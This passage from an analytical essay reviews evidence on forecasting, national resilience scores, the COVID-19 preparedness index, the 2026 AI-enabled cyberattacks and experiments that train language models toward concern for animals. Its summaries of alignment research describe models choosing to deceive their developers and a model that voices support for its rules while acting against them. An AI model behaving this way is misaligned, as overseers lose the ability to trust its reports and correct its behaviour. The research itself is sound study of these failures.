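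None of these designs makes a distant outcome easier to predict. The foundation can use a lottery to estimate the effect on an exercise in 2028, but if it treats the exercise as a stand-in for the AI transition, it is again assuming surrogacy.

### How good the forecasters are

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) asks its staff to attach probabilities to predictions when they investigate grants. In 2022 it published results for 743 predictions that had come due. The average Brier score was 0.217, only somewhat better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%. The staff's probabilities were mostly about right, except that predictions they called at least 90% likely came true less often than that. The staff were less good at telling which predictions would come true, which is what a funder most wants to know when choosing between projects.

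The funder deserves credit for scoring its predictions. But they were mostly about what would happen after a grant, such as whether an organisation would hire a certain number of people. Even if all of these had been correct, that would not show that the staff could estimate what the money had changed. About half of the predictions were also about events no more than two years away.

Forecasts about AI have been worse, and most have underestimated progress. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue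 by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted a score of only 32% on a hard mathematics benchmark by the end of 2026, and AI models reached 94% by September.

If forecasters all err in the same direction, averaging their answers doesn't remove the error. This could affect the rankings of indicators above, because superforecasters supplied the numbers for the most thorough one. If they underestimated how fast AI will progress, they probably also underestimated the chance of seeing early warning signs by 2030, so their values of q, and the scores that depend on them, may be wrong. The foundation should also ask AI specialists and, where possible, choose indicators that will be settled in one or two years.

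Todd's results don't show that superforecasters are wrong about how dangerous AI is, or about whether competent governments will handle it better. The Forecasting Research Institute asks, but doesn't answer, how much we should trust a side's claims about 2100 if it turns out to be right about 2030. Someone may be good at extrapolating revenue but have no special insight into civil services.

AI may be able to help forecast effects. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models the plans economists had registered before running their studies and asked them to predict the results. She tested each model only on studies whose findings came out after its knowledge cutoff. Nearly all the studies were randomised, so the models were predicting what a programme would change, which is the kind of forecast a funder needs.

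The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 predictions about 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about 0.8 points on a test with a standard deviation of 15 points. Guessing the average effect found in the other papers gave a median error of 0.082 standard deviations. The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. For five of the six models, ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time did so between 75% and 83% of the time.

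These are impressive results for studies with a clear treatment and a measurable outcome. They may overstate the models' accuracy, because Vivalt could use only well-described studies and findings that matched a registered question closely enough. The models tended to do better when the plans were longer. Before its lottery, the foundation could write a detailed plan, have several models predict the grant's effect on the exercise, and compare their predictions with those of human forecasters.

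The network's effect on the AI transition is much harder to predict. If the network raised the chance of a good transition from 60% to 60.1%, the effect would be about 0.002 standard deviations, because a yes-or-no outcome with a 60% chance has a standard deviation of 0.49. Even if a model could predict the AI transition as well as Astra predicted economists' experiments, its typical error would be about 26 times as large as the effect. The model has a far better chance of predicting the effect on the exercise, where the network might add 25 percentage points, or about half a standard deviation, and the foundation will find out by the end of 2028 whether it did.

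## Resilience scores and what happened when shocks came

To forecast how a country will do in an exercise or a real AI emergency, it helps to know how well prepared it already is. Researchers have built many preparedness scores, mostly for familiar shocks such as floods and epidemics. A score is useful to a funder only if it has predictive validity, meaning that scores taken in advance predict later outcomes. Nobody can check this yet for the AI transition. But the best-known score for pandemics came out in October 2019, shortly before COVID-19, and researchers have argued ever since about how well it predicted countries' outcomes.

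### Scoring a country in advance

In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to score countries' resilience to AI. They argue that the harm an AI model does depends partly on where people use it. For example, a model that helps amateurs break into computer networks is more dangerous in a country whose hospitals run old, unpatched software. Companies test their models before release but rarely examine the societies where people will use them.

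The framework groups a country's characteristics under three headings. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make a society more susceptible to harm. Coping capacity covers whatever helps it respond and recover immediately after a shock. Adaptive capacity covers policies that reduce the risk over the following years. Nobody can measure these directly, so an assessor chooses indicators to stand in for them. The table lists some suggested indicators for two kinds of attack that AI could make easier.

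| | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on online services, share of businesses already suffering attacks | Hospital beds per person, population density, presence of terrorist groups |
| Coping capacity | Incident response teams, number of security professionals, speed of installing software fixes | Emergency plans, stockpiles of medicines, trained first responders |
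| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists, security standards for infrastructure | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA, long-term health planning |

Much of this is non-AI work, and Gandhi and colleagues say the framework could support policies "that are not AI-specific". But this supports only the claim that AI makes ordinary biosecurity and cybersecurity more valuable. It doesn't show whether a pandemic agency would help in an AI emergency unrelated to disease. Gandhi and colleagues also considered a category for loss of control over AI systems, but left it out because they thought the definitions were too underdeveloped.

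They tried the framework on Australia, using public data, and some indicators conflicted. Australia ranked fifth in the world on one measure of its healthcare system, but had only 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A United Nations agency put Australia in the top tier for cybersecurity, but only 15% of its government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. Some of the data were thin. For example, one entry on Australia's readiness for chemical and biological incidents is a B− grade from Claude, an AI model.

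The main difficulty was the lack of a baseline. Gandhi and colleagues had not defined how much resilience would be enough, and they had no comparable figures for other countries, so they couldn't say whether Australia's figures were good or bad and didn't attempt an overall score. Many of their sources were rankings, which show which countries are ahead but not whether any of them is prepared. The obvious way to set a baseline is to find out what level of each indicator accompanied good results in past shocks, but there have been hardly any AI shocks to learn from.

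In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) extended the framework to companies that deploy AI agents, systems that plan and use tools to carry out tasks. They wrote 16 indicators, such as whether a company can quickly halt an agent that misbehaves and whether it publicly reports incidents. They then searched 21 public Microsoft documents for 306 keywords and kept 142 relevant passages. The documents covered the indicators best where resilience matched what Microsoft sells, such as security products. Coverage was weaker where a commitment might be costly, such as firm limits on what its agents may do and remedies for people the agents harm.

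Simons and colleagues acknowledge that this measures what Microsoft discloses, which may differ from what it does. They suggest checking whether companies that cover more of the indicators have fewer or less serious incidents. This would test the indicators' predictive validity, but one of the indicators is the public reporting of incidents, so the companies that score best on it will appear to have the most incidents.

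According to Simons and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats societal resilience as important to investigate further. It also argues that the benefits of resilience are spread so widely that nobody has much incentive to pay for it. Policymakers are already deciding whether to fund resilience measures. Gandhi and colleagues, citing the previous year's edition, describe the evidence for the effectiveness of safeguards against advanced AI as "still emerging". For now, the best evidence about resilience scores comes from the pandemic.

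### The index that came out before COVID-19

Gandhi and colleagues took many of their figures on biological risks from the Global Health Security Index, which ranked the United States first. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security produce the index. *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic* describes how the two organisations score 195 countries on 140 questions in six categories: prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", which includes government effectiveness and public confidence in government.

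The index looked reasonable on pre-pandemic data. Researchers writing for PHCC, a New Zealand public-health group, had found that for every 10 additional points a country scored, the share of its deaths due to communicable diseases was 4.8% lower. But this was a fairly easy test, because rich countries tend to score well and also lose few people to diseases such as malaria.

Preparedness scores did less well in the COVID-19 pandemic. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health preparedness*, hypothesised that countries with higher scores would detect their first case sooner and have fewer deaths. In the first months, higher scores instead went weakly with more deaths per million (a correlation of 0.31, on a scale from −1 to 1). Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly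 developed countries fared worse in COVID-19*, noted that most published tests of the Global Health Security index had concluded that it failed.

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, ran a much more careful test on 177 countries, covering January 2020 to September 2021. They used estimates that corrected for unreported cases and deaths. They measured the share of people who caught the virus separately from the share of infected people who died, because a country might be good at preventing infections but bad at treating them. They adjusted both for conditions a government can't quickly change, such as income and the age of the population, then looked for associations with 28 measures of preparedness, health care, government and society.

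Neither the index nor its components were associated with either outcome. The Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary assessment that the World Health Organization launched after the West African Ebola epidemic, predicted them no better. Government effectiveness also made no detectable difference, which counts against the argument that competent governments cope better with shocks in general.

Trust was a better predictor of infections. Denmark is at about the 75th percentile for both trust in government and trust in other people. The model implies that if every country had had at least Denmark's level of trust in government, there would have been 12.9% fewer infections worldwide (95% uncertainty interval 5.7% to 17.8%). For trust in other people, the reduction is 40.3% (24.3% to 51.4%). One possible reason is vaccination, because among the richer countries, where vaccines were easier to get,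 those with more trust vaccinated more people. Trust was not associated with the share of infected people who died.

These figures are based on the assumption that trust caused the difference, but Bollyky and colleagues warn that they did not design the study to establish causes. Countries where people distrust each other also tend to have more inequality and corruption, either of which might be the real cause. Still, this is some of the best available evidence that a more united society copes better with a shock. How far it applies to AI depends on the kind of emergency. In a pandemic, millions of people have to change their behaviour, but the outcome of an AI emergency might depend on what a few engineers and ministers do within a few hours.

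### How a different measure of deaths changed the answer

A year later, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion about the index in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*. They used excess deaths, the number of deaths from all causes above what is expected in normal times, because this figure depends less on how many people a country tested. They also adjusted for age differently.

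They first calculated how many people would have died of COVID-19 in each country if each age group had died at the American rate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has 9 million people under 65 and 1 million older people, and that the American death rates for those groups are 0.1% and 1%. Expected deaths are then 9,000 + 10,000, or 19,000. If the country actually had 38,000 excess deaths, its ratio of excess deaths to expected deaths is 2. A country with a young population can have few deaths per person and still have a high ratio.

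This adjustment changed the correlation between the index and excess deaths across 183 countries from 0.11, which could easily have been chance, to −0.39. When Ledesma and colleagues also allowed for national income, each additional 5 points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower (interval 0.06 to 0.37), a substantial difference given that the worldwide average ratio was 1.79.

They also examined the parts of the index separately. The table shows some parts relevant to non-AI work, with intervals adjusted for the large number of comparisons.

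| Part of the index | Change in the ratio for 5 more points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.21 | −0.32 to −0.10 |
| Public confidence in government | −0.08 | −0.14 to −0.02 |
| Cross-border agreements on health emergencies | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.01 |
| Epidemiology workforce | −0.07 | −0.15 to 0.01 |
| Exercising response plans | −0.11 | −0.29 to 0.06 |
| Real-time surveillance and reporting | −0.02 | −0.08 to 0.04 |

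The foundation that wants to link ten countries' disease laboratories might find the row on cross-border agreements more encouraging than the row on surveillance. The table's first row directly contradicts Bollyky and colleagues on government effectiveness, even though both teams used death estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research institute. This may be partly because Bollyky and colleagues looked at infections and deaths per infection separately. If better government slightly reduced both, each effect might be too small to detect even though the combined effect on deaths was detectable.

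A bigger problem with the new result is that the association disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues replaced the institute's estimates of excess deaths with those of the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. The change in the ratio for 5 more points became 0.07 with the WHO's estimates and 0.01 with *The Economist*'s, and both intervals included zero. Only the risk environment category was still associated with fewer deaths. Many countries do not record deaths completely, so all three sources use models to fill the gaps. If the institute's model uses facts about a country that are related to preparedness, it may have created some of the association. But Ledesma and colleagues point out that the other two models rely more on reported COVID-19 deaths, which well-prepared countries count more fully.

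The way deaths are counted clearly affects whether better-prepared countries appear to have higher or lower death rates. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* compares three versions of the death rate 300 days after each country's first case. For each 10% increase in a country's index score, reported deaths were 3% higher. After a correction for missing data, deaths were 7% lower, and after a further correction for age, about 10% lower. Only the last result came close to statistical significance.

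The same index and countries can also support opposite conclusions depending on when deaths are counted. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared index scores with COVID-19 deaths per person in the major countries of the European Union and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic the correlation was 0.52, so countries rated as better prepared tended to have more deaths per person. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55.

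Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, used only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records from 2015 to 2024, which avoided most of the guesswork about deaths. They compared each country's deaths with its own earlier trend. In 2020 and 2021, countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality. But when the researchers analysed advanced and emerging economies separately, the association weakened and in most years was no longer significant. Advanced economies scored about 10 points higher on average and had fewer excess deaths, which accounted for most of the original pattern. The researchers concluded that the index is better understood as an indicator of a country's general capacity than as a predictor of deaths among similar countries.

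This is probably the fairest reading of the evidence so far, although Jang and colleagues sampled few poor countries, and dividing 59 countries into two groups makes a modest effect hard to detect. The result is discouraging for a funder, who can't use a score that mainly distinguishes rich countries from poorer ones to tell whether a grant that raises one country's score by 5 points will save anyone.

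### Choosing the outcome before the shock

Age and missing data affect death counts, so the later studies were right to adjust for them. But these adjustments came after the first results had made the index look bad. According to the GHS Index website, the team that obtained the favourable result included researchers from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index. They published the unfavourable results they got with the other death estimates, so there is no reason to suspect them of hiding anything. Still, nobody can now tell which analysis they or their critics would have chosen before seeing the results.

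Three sources of death estimates, two ways of treating age, three end dates and two ways of allowing for income already give 36 possible analyses. Even if the index were unrelated to deaths and the data had no biases, about two of the 36 would be expected to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level by chance.

A prediction published with the index's scores in October 2019 could have prevented much of this argument. For example, the prediction might have been that in the next pandemic, countries with higher scores would have fewer excess deaths over the first two years, after adjusting for age, than other countries with similar incomes. It could also have specified the source of the death counts and how small a difference would count as failure. Anyone who publishes a resilience score for AI can still include such a prediction.

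Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, defend the scores, partly by questioning the data. They argue that better-prepared countries count more of their deaths, and that a single death total doesn't show how a country did at different stages or how much social and economic disruption it avoided. They add that comparing countries at one moment is a poor way to judge policies that governments kept changing.

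Stoto and colleagues' more important argument is that these scores are meant to reveal gaps, such as a shortage of laboratories, so that governments and donors can fill them. Nobody designed the scores to predict outcomes, and they don't measure whether leaders will use the laboratories well or whether people will trust those leaders. Stoto and colleagues think it would be wrong to include leadership and trust when holding countries to account, because countries can't hold one another accountable for having good leaders. In their view, the capacities that the scores measure are necessary for a good response but not sufficient.

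The United States seems to fit this description. It had the highest score in the world, but Ledesma and colleagues found that 40 of the 57 high-income countries in their analysis had a lower death ratio. The researchers blame states that followed different strategies, rules that delayed testing, and confusing messages to the public. A checklist of laboratories and plans would not have revealed these problems.

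If the capacities are necessary, however, countries without them should do badly. Bollyky and colleagues name Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic as low-scoring countries that had low infection and death rates after adjustment. The estimates for some of these countries may be wrong, but if they are right, a high score was not necessary for a good result, at least in this pandemic. Stoto and colleagues would then have to say which capacities are necessary, and for what.

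Anyone who uses the scores in an argument about AI can't also defend them by saying that they were never meant to predict anything. A funder who pays to raise the score because this should improve the AI transition is relying on a prediction. A health ministry isn't in the same position, because it can use a checklist to find out what it lacks without knowing exactly how many lives each item will save. Stoto and colleagues cite the result of Ledesma and colleagues as a sign that the index is a good measure of resilience, so they seem to agree that prediction matters to some extent.

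### Drought and hunger in Niger and Ethiopia

Poor rural households suffer shocks far more often than countries have pandemics, so researchers have had more chances to test resilience scores for households. In *Caveat utilitor*, Upton, Constenla-Villoslada and Barrett (2022) compared three popular methods using surveys that followed nationally representative samples of households in Niger and Ethiopia. Two, from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization and the consultancy TANGO International, combine many characteristics of a household into an index. The third, by Cissé and Barrett, estimates the probability that a household will stay above some minimum standard of living.

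The three methods ranked households differently, even at the top and bottom of the rankings, so an aid agency's choice of method could change which families it helps. A later University of Copenhagen comparison in rural Ethiopia also found that the least resilient fifth of households was partly different under each method it tested. Researchers also don't agree on which outcome to tie resilience measures to. *Estimating Multidimensional Development Resilience* (2025) describes how some use food security or nutrition and others use consumption.

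None of the three methods predicted very well which households would later have enough food. When Upton and colleagues tested them on data they had not used to build the scores, all three wrongly classed many households as resilient and many others as not resilient. The researchers could not say what the scores added to simpler measures, such as a household's spending or recent diet.

This suggests that a country's resilience score for the AI transition should predict outcomes better than income per person does, since income is free to look up. If a score with fifty indicators can't do that, the funder should ask what the other indicators add. If specialists with repeated household surveys and frequent shocks to test against have achieved only modest accuracy, a score for the AI transition deserves less confidence, because nobody has checked one against any outcome.

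### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

AI has begun to cause shocks that could serve as tests. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, November 2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, or fewer than 7 a day, according to *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, November 2026).

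Researchers could test whether countries that scored well before September coped better afterwards. They should use scores for general strengths, such as effective government, public trust or pandemic preparedness, to test whether these also help when the emergency comes from AI. Scores for all of these existed before the attacks. Good cybersecurity ratings ought to predict good results too, but that would be little evidence about non-AI work. As with the pandemic, the researchers should compare countries with similar incomes.

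It is harder to decide whether to adjust for cybersecurity as well. A competent government may suffer less damage because it invested in cybersecurity years ago, and comparing only countries with equally good cybersecurity would hide this benefit. The researchers should therefore do the analysis both ways. The unadjusted analysis tests whether competence helps at all, and the adjusted one tests whether it helps in some further way, such as through a faster response.

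The outcome should matter to people and be hard to hide, such as the hours that hospitals, power companies and other essential services are out of action. Researchers could compare the six months before September with the six months after. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the average rises from 10 hours to 14 in countries with high scores and from 12 hours to 24 in countries with low scores. The increase is 4 hours in the first group and 12 in the second, so high scores went with an increase that was 8 hours smaller. Comparing the changes removes any difference between the groups that already existed in the spring, but it still assumes that both groups would have had the same increase if their scores had been equal.

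Reported breaches would be a much worse outcome measure, for the same reason that reported deaths were. Suppose breaches double from 100 to 200 in each of two countries, but one country records 80% of them and the other 20%. Reported breaches then rise by 80 in the first country and by only 20 in the second. Comparing percentage changes solves this, because reported breaches double in both. But if publicity about AI leads the second country to record 40% of breaches instead of 20%, its reports will rise from 20 to 80, and breaches there will appear to have quadrupled. The Japanese figures may include some of this effect.

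Unlike a virus, attackers also choose their targets. They may prefer countries with more money to steal or with governments they dislike, and they may avoid organisations that look well defended. Newsweek (December 2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, reported that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. Researchers could measure how heavily attackers target each country by connecting identical decoy computers to the internet in each one and counting the attempts to break in. This would miss attacks aimed at a particular hospital or power company, but it would be better than assuming every country faced the same threat.

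Disruptions in different countries are not independent either. Gandhi and colleagues mention that a faulty software update from one American company, CrowdStrike, cost Australia over a billion Australian dollars in 2024. If attackers broke into such a supplier, dozens of countries might be disrupted on the same day, whatever their resilience scores. Researchers who treated these disruptions as separate events would be far too confident in their results.

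The National Cyber Security Centre said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all the ones it had seen. Its experts know the attacks well and may be right, but they did not measure the effect of good practice. That would require comparing organisations that already followed it in August with similar ones that did not, and counting how many in each group the attackers breached.

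Australia might be a good place to try this because its government already checks which public bodies meet its security requirements. Comparing bodies within one country would hold the law, the language and the duty to report fairly constant. Bodies that meet the requirements may still differ from the others, for example by having better managers or fewer secrets worth stealing. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing bodies of similar size that do similar work.

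The comparison between countries should change a funder's mind somewhat. Suppose the funder thinks there is a 40% chance that general government competence helps with AI-related shocks. With so few countries and such messy data, there might be only a 50% chance of finding an association if the claim is true, and a 15% chance of finding one through accident or bias if it is false. Finding an association would then raise the funder's estimate to 69%, and finding none would lower it to 28%. The researchers should publish their choice of scores, outcomes and dates before they look at the data on disruption. If they wait until the spring of 2027, readers may not believe that they chose before looking.

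Even a clear result would apply to only one kind of shock. If the attacks were mostly familiar ones carried out faster, they test whether countries can follow established practices well under pressure. But many worries about the AI transition concern events for which no good practice exists yet.

### What exercises can add

An emergency exercise avoids some of these difficulties because every country can face the same attack. Nobody has to work out whom the attackers preferred or how many incidents went unreported. Organisers can choose emergencies that have not happened yet, such as an AI system that copies itself to computers in several countries. They can also watch how people make decisions, which the pandemic scores left out. Stoto and colleagues quote an independent panel on the pandemic that wanted measures of preparedness to include "the points at which coordination structures and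 decision-making may fail".

An exercise would be most useful to the foundation if it showed whether skills from disease work carry over to AI. The foundation already plans to test its network with an exercise in which an AI system disrupts power grids. It could add a similarly structured exercise about an outbreak and have all twenty applicant countries do both in random order. Suppose the ten countries that won a place in the network by lottery score 20 points higher than the others in the outbreak exercise but only 2 points higher in the AI exercise. The network would then be preparing countries for outbreaks, but the foundation would have little reason to claim that it also helps with AI.

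In the analysis by Ledesma and colleagues, countries that scored higher for exercising their response plans did not have clearly fewer deaths. The score reflects whether a country holds exercises at all, which is not in itself evidence of readiness, because a country can hold one every year without learning anything. Some exercises follow a script that everyone has read. Ministers may send their deputies, and nobody has to shut down a real power station or explain that decision to voters.

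It is therefore unclear whether good performance in an exercise predicts good performance in an emergency. The foundation could help to find out by publishing each country's result and waiting for real incidents. If 12 of the 20 countries had a serious cyberattack over the next two years, the foundation could check whether those that did best in the exercise also restored their services fastest. With only 12 countries, the correlation would have to be about 0.58 or stronger to reach the usual level of statistical significance, so the foundation would probably miss a weaker but still useful relationship. Several funders could get a better answer by using the same exercise and combining their results.

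## Testing claims about norms and values

The claim that animal advocacy will lead AI systems to treat animals better is easier to test, at least in part, than most claims about the AI transition. Researchers can make two copies of an AI model, train one on extra text about animals, and ask both the same questions. They can't run a similar experiment on countries to test how public trust affects the response to a shock.

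For the claim to be true, advocacy has to change what people write or what AI companies decide. That has to change either the text models learn from or the written guidelines companies train them to follow. Models then have to behave differently, and the difference has to persist in more capable systems. Researchers have run several experiments on how text affects models' behaviour but have hardly tested whether campaigns produce enough text to have an effect. Many of the experiments come from one small group, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), which wants AI to care more about animals and has written both training texts and the tests that measure their effect. Other researchers should try to repeat CaML's results, though its dual role is no reason to dismiss them.

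### How models treat animals now

Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, showed 17 language models 1,003 statements in which, for example, someone praises a pigskin jacket or enjoys shooting pheasants. On average, the models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist, meaning that they discriminate by species, but only 34% as morally wrong. They classified statements about fur as wrong more often (49%) than statements about meat (28%), much as people in Western countries do. A model would have to classify even praise for a leather jacket as wrong to score 100%, so the test partly measures agreement with a moral view that most people reject.

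A model's answers about animal welfare may also be a poor guide to its actions. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026), ten models booked trips for customers who didn't mention animal welfare. For a customer who wanted an authentic spectacle in Seville, for example, a model could book a bullfight or a flamenco show. Choosing at random would have avoided animal exploitation 65% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided it 64.7% of the time, and the two worst only 19%. But the researchers deliberately made the exploitative option the closest match to each request, so a low score may partly reflect how well a model followed the customer's request. Nobody has measured how human travel agents would do.

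*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) had nine models drive tractors. When an animal blocked the way, a model could drive over it without penalty or go around it, which usually used a little fuel. The researchers told the models that the crew's score would depend partly on its morality, but didn't mention animals. The models drove over between 0.4% and 98.8% of the animals they met. When the researchers removed the line about morality, all six reasoning models they could compare drove over more than 84%. Small changes to the rest of the instructions also mattered. Including four points about how the tractor worked raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate from 3% to 18%.

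Of four models given both tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the travel-agent test and worst on the tractor test. A model therefore doesn't have a single attitude to animals that any reasonable test would reveal. Advocates who want to show that AI systems have improved should name their test in advance.

### What happens when researchers add text

Companies train a language model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict a vast amount of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, the company trains it to be a useful assistant by giving it example conversations and rewarding good answers. Some companies add midtraining between these two stages, in which the model learns from a smaller set of chosen documents.

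In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on about 2,500 pro-animal documents. They trained another copy on a similar number of questions about animals, paired with compassionate answers. They then tested both copies on ANIMA, a set of 26 questions on subjects such as farming and urban planning. An AI judge scored the answers on up to 13 criteria, such as whether they acknowledged that animals can feel pain. The researchers then trained both copies on ordinary examples unrelated to animals and repeated the test.

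| Ordinary examples added afterwards | Copy trained on documents | Copy trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents had a large advantage at first, but it was gone after 5,000 ordinary examples. The comparison was uneven because the first copy learned from about 27 times as much pro-animal text as the second. Both copies had learned from pro-animal material, so the table doesn't show whether either ended up kinder to animals than a model that had seen none.

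In another experiment, which is more useful for that question, they trained one model on documents about animal welfare and another on documents about urban density. The first scored 55.7% on ANIMA and the second 44.8%. The first model also showed more compassion towards humans, though its documents never mentioned them, and this difference remained after ordinary training. The subject of the text clearly matters, at least in a small model.

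But these documents were very different from leaflets. An AI model wrote them from a template, in the style of reports from respected institutions on the benefits of considering welfare. They worked better when they claimed that AI assistants naturally develop empathy for animals than when they didn't mention AI. This supports writing material specifically to influence AI, but it's weaker evidence for ordinary advocacy, which rarely mentions AI.

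Some pro-animal writing may even make AI models less pro-animal. Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, trained two small models on sets of 100 short passages about animals and measured how strongly they preferred a pro-animal answer to an alternative. Before this training, both models preferred the pro-animal answer on 48 of 50 items. Passages with words such as "cruelty" strengthened the preference, while hedged language and concrete description weakened it compared with matched passages that lacked them. Most sets of passages left the smaller model less pro-animal than before. Many of the effects were weaker on the larger model, so they may be weaker still on the far larger models that people use.

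### Whether the effect lasts

*Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) started with a model that CaML had trained on 3,000 compassionate texts. The model scored 60.2% on the English questions in a longer version of ANIMA. After training on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness, such as summaries and answers to factual questions, it scored 35.7%. After training on 5,000 programming examples instead, it scored 65.2%, about the same as before. The kind of later training therefore seems to matter as well as the amount.

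It is less clear that the helpfulness examples removed compassion in particular, because they also cut the score by 33 points on control questions, which test whether a model avoids showing moral concern for things that can't suffer. A model that had only become less compassionate should still have done well on those, so this model's answers may have become worse in general. To find out, the researchers would have to give the same helpfulness training to a copy that had never seen the compassionate texts.

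Two larger studies on other subjects support different conclusions. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They asked the models to choose between acceptable actions and "misaligned" ones, such as deceiving their developers. A model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding documents about well-behaved AI, about 1% of the training text, cut this to 9%. After the same extensive post-training, the two models chose the misaligned action 34% and 9% of the time, respectively, when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest.

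Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that such effects can also be fragile, even in a model with 110 billion parameters. They trained the model on documents about people who choose trading ships according to a charter of ethical rules. They then gave it 8,192 practice decisions in which the charter and the pursuit of profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the practice decisions with ones that favoured profit, it followed the charter only 13% of the time. It still endorsed the charter in conversation, so testing only its stated opinions would not have revealed the change.

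The most likely explanation for the difference is that an effect lasts if later training doesn't contradict it. Training an assistant to please its users may well contradict concern for animals, since some users want a recipe for roast lamb or tickets to a bullfight. If so, advocates need to know what is in the post-training data as well as what is on the web, but companies rarely publish post-training data in full.

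Researchers can't test whether the effect will last in systems that don't exist yet, but they can repeat the same experiment on increasingly large models and see whether the effect shrinks. Jotautaitė and colleagues found no consistent tendency for more capable models to condemn the mistreatment of animals more often, so advocates can't assume that greater capability will solve the problem. Text on the web has an advantage over a company's own training examples because each new model can learn from it again. That advantage would end if companies stopped training models on web text, as Lizka and West warn they might.

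### How much text a campaign produces

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the text themselves, but a real campaign has to get enough text into the training data to make a difference. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) is the only study of actual advocacy. It examined 125 edits to 115 Wikipedia articles by volunteers called the Pro-Animal Wikipedians. Most major training sets include Wikipedia, often with extra weight.

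The researchers trained a small model on 118 passages from the edits and 118 random passages from Wikipedia. They then estimated how much each passage had helped the model predict questions about the animal-welfare policies of particular restaurants, supermarkets and politicians. In all five runs, each with the passages in a different order, the ten most influential passages were from the volunteers' edits. For unrelated questions about the same companies and people, such as how many stores a supermarket has, the edits did no better than chance.

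The result is unsurprising, since passages about animal welfare should help a model predict questions about animal welfare. It is also weak evidence about the model's values, because a model can learn to predict a sentence about battery cages without objecting to them. When Brazilek and Dunn tried a similar measure, the apparent effects almost disappeared once they matched the vocabulary of the passages, because the model had been learning the words rather than the opinion.

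The edits also made up half of the text in this experiment, but they are a tiny part of a real training set. If each edit is 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), all 125 total 37,500 tokens, or about one in 400 million of a 15-trillion-token training set. Even if training uses Wikipedia nine times as often as other text, the edits are only about one token in 44 million. Brazilek and colleagues argue that the edits' influence on leading models is only two to five times weaker than in their experiment. But their calculation starts from the roughly one trillion tokens of a small model's pretraining, and they measured the influence in a set of 236 passages.

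They also point out that news articles and press releases repeat much of the information in the edits, which would reinforce the message. This is plausible, but it makes the edits less important, because a model could learn the same facts without them. It may be more encouraging for ordinary campaigns, because several of the most influential edits described concrete events, such as a supermarket's promise to stop selling eggs from caged hens by 2027, and companies may make such promises only because campaigners demand them.

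The travel-agent study offers some evidence about publicity of this kind. For each of 13 activities, Brazilek and colleagues estimated what share of internet searches, news coverage and Wikipedia text concerned animal welfare. Models tended to avoid activities with a higher share (rank correlation 0.58). The total amount of publicity about welfare was a weaker predictor (0.30), and that correlation could easily have been chance. With only 13 activities, neither figure is very reliable. An activity's cruelty might also explain both why it is criticised and why models avoid it, even if the criticism itself had no effect.

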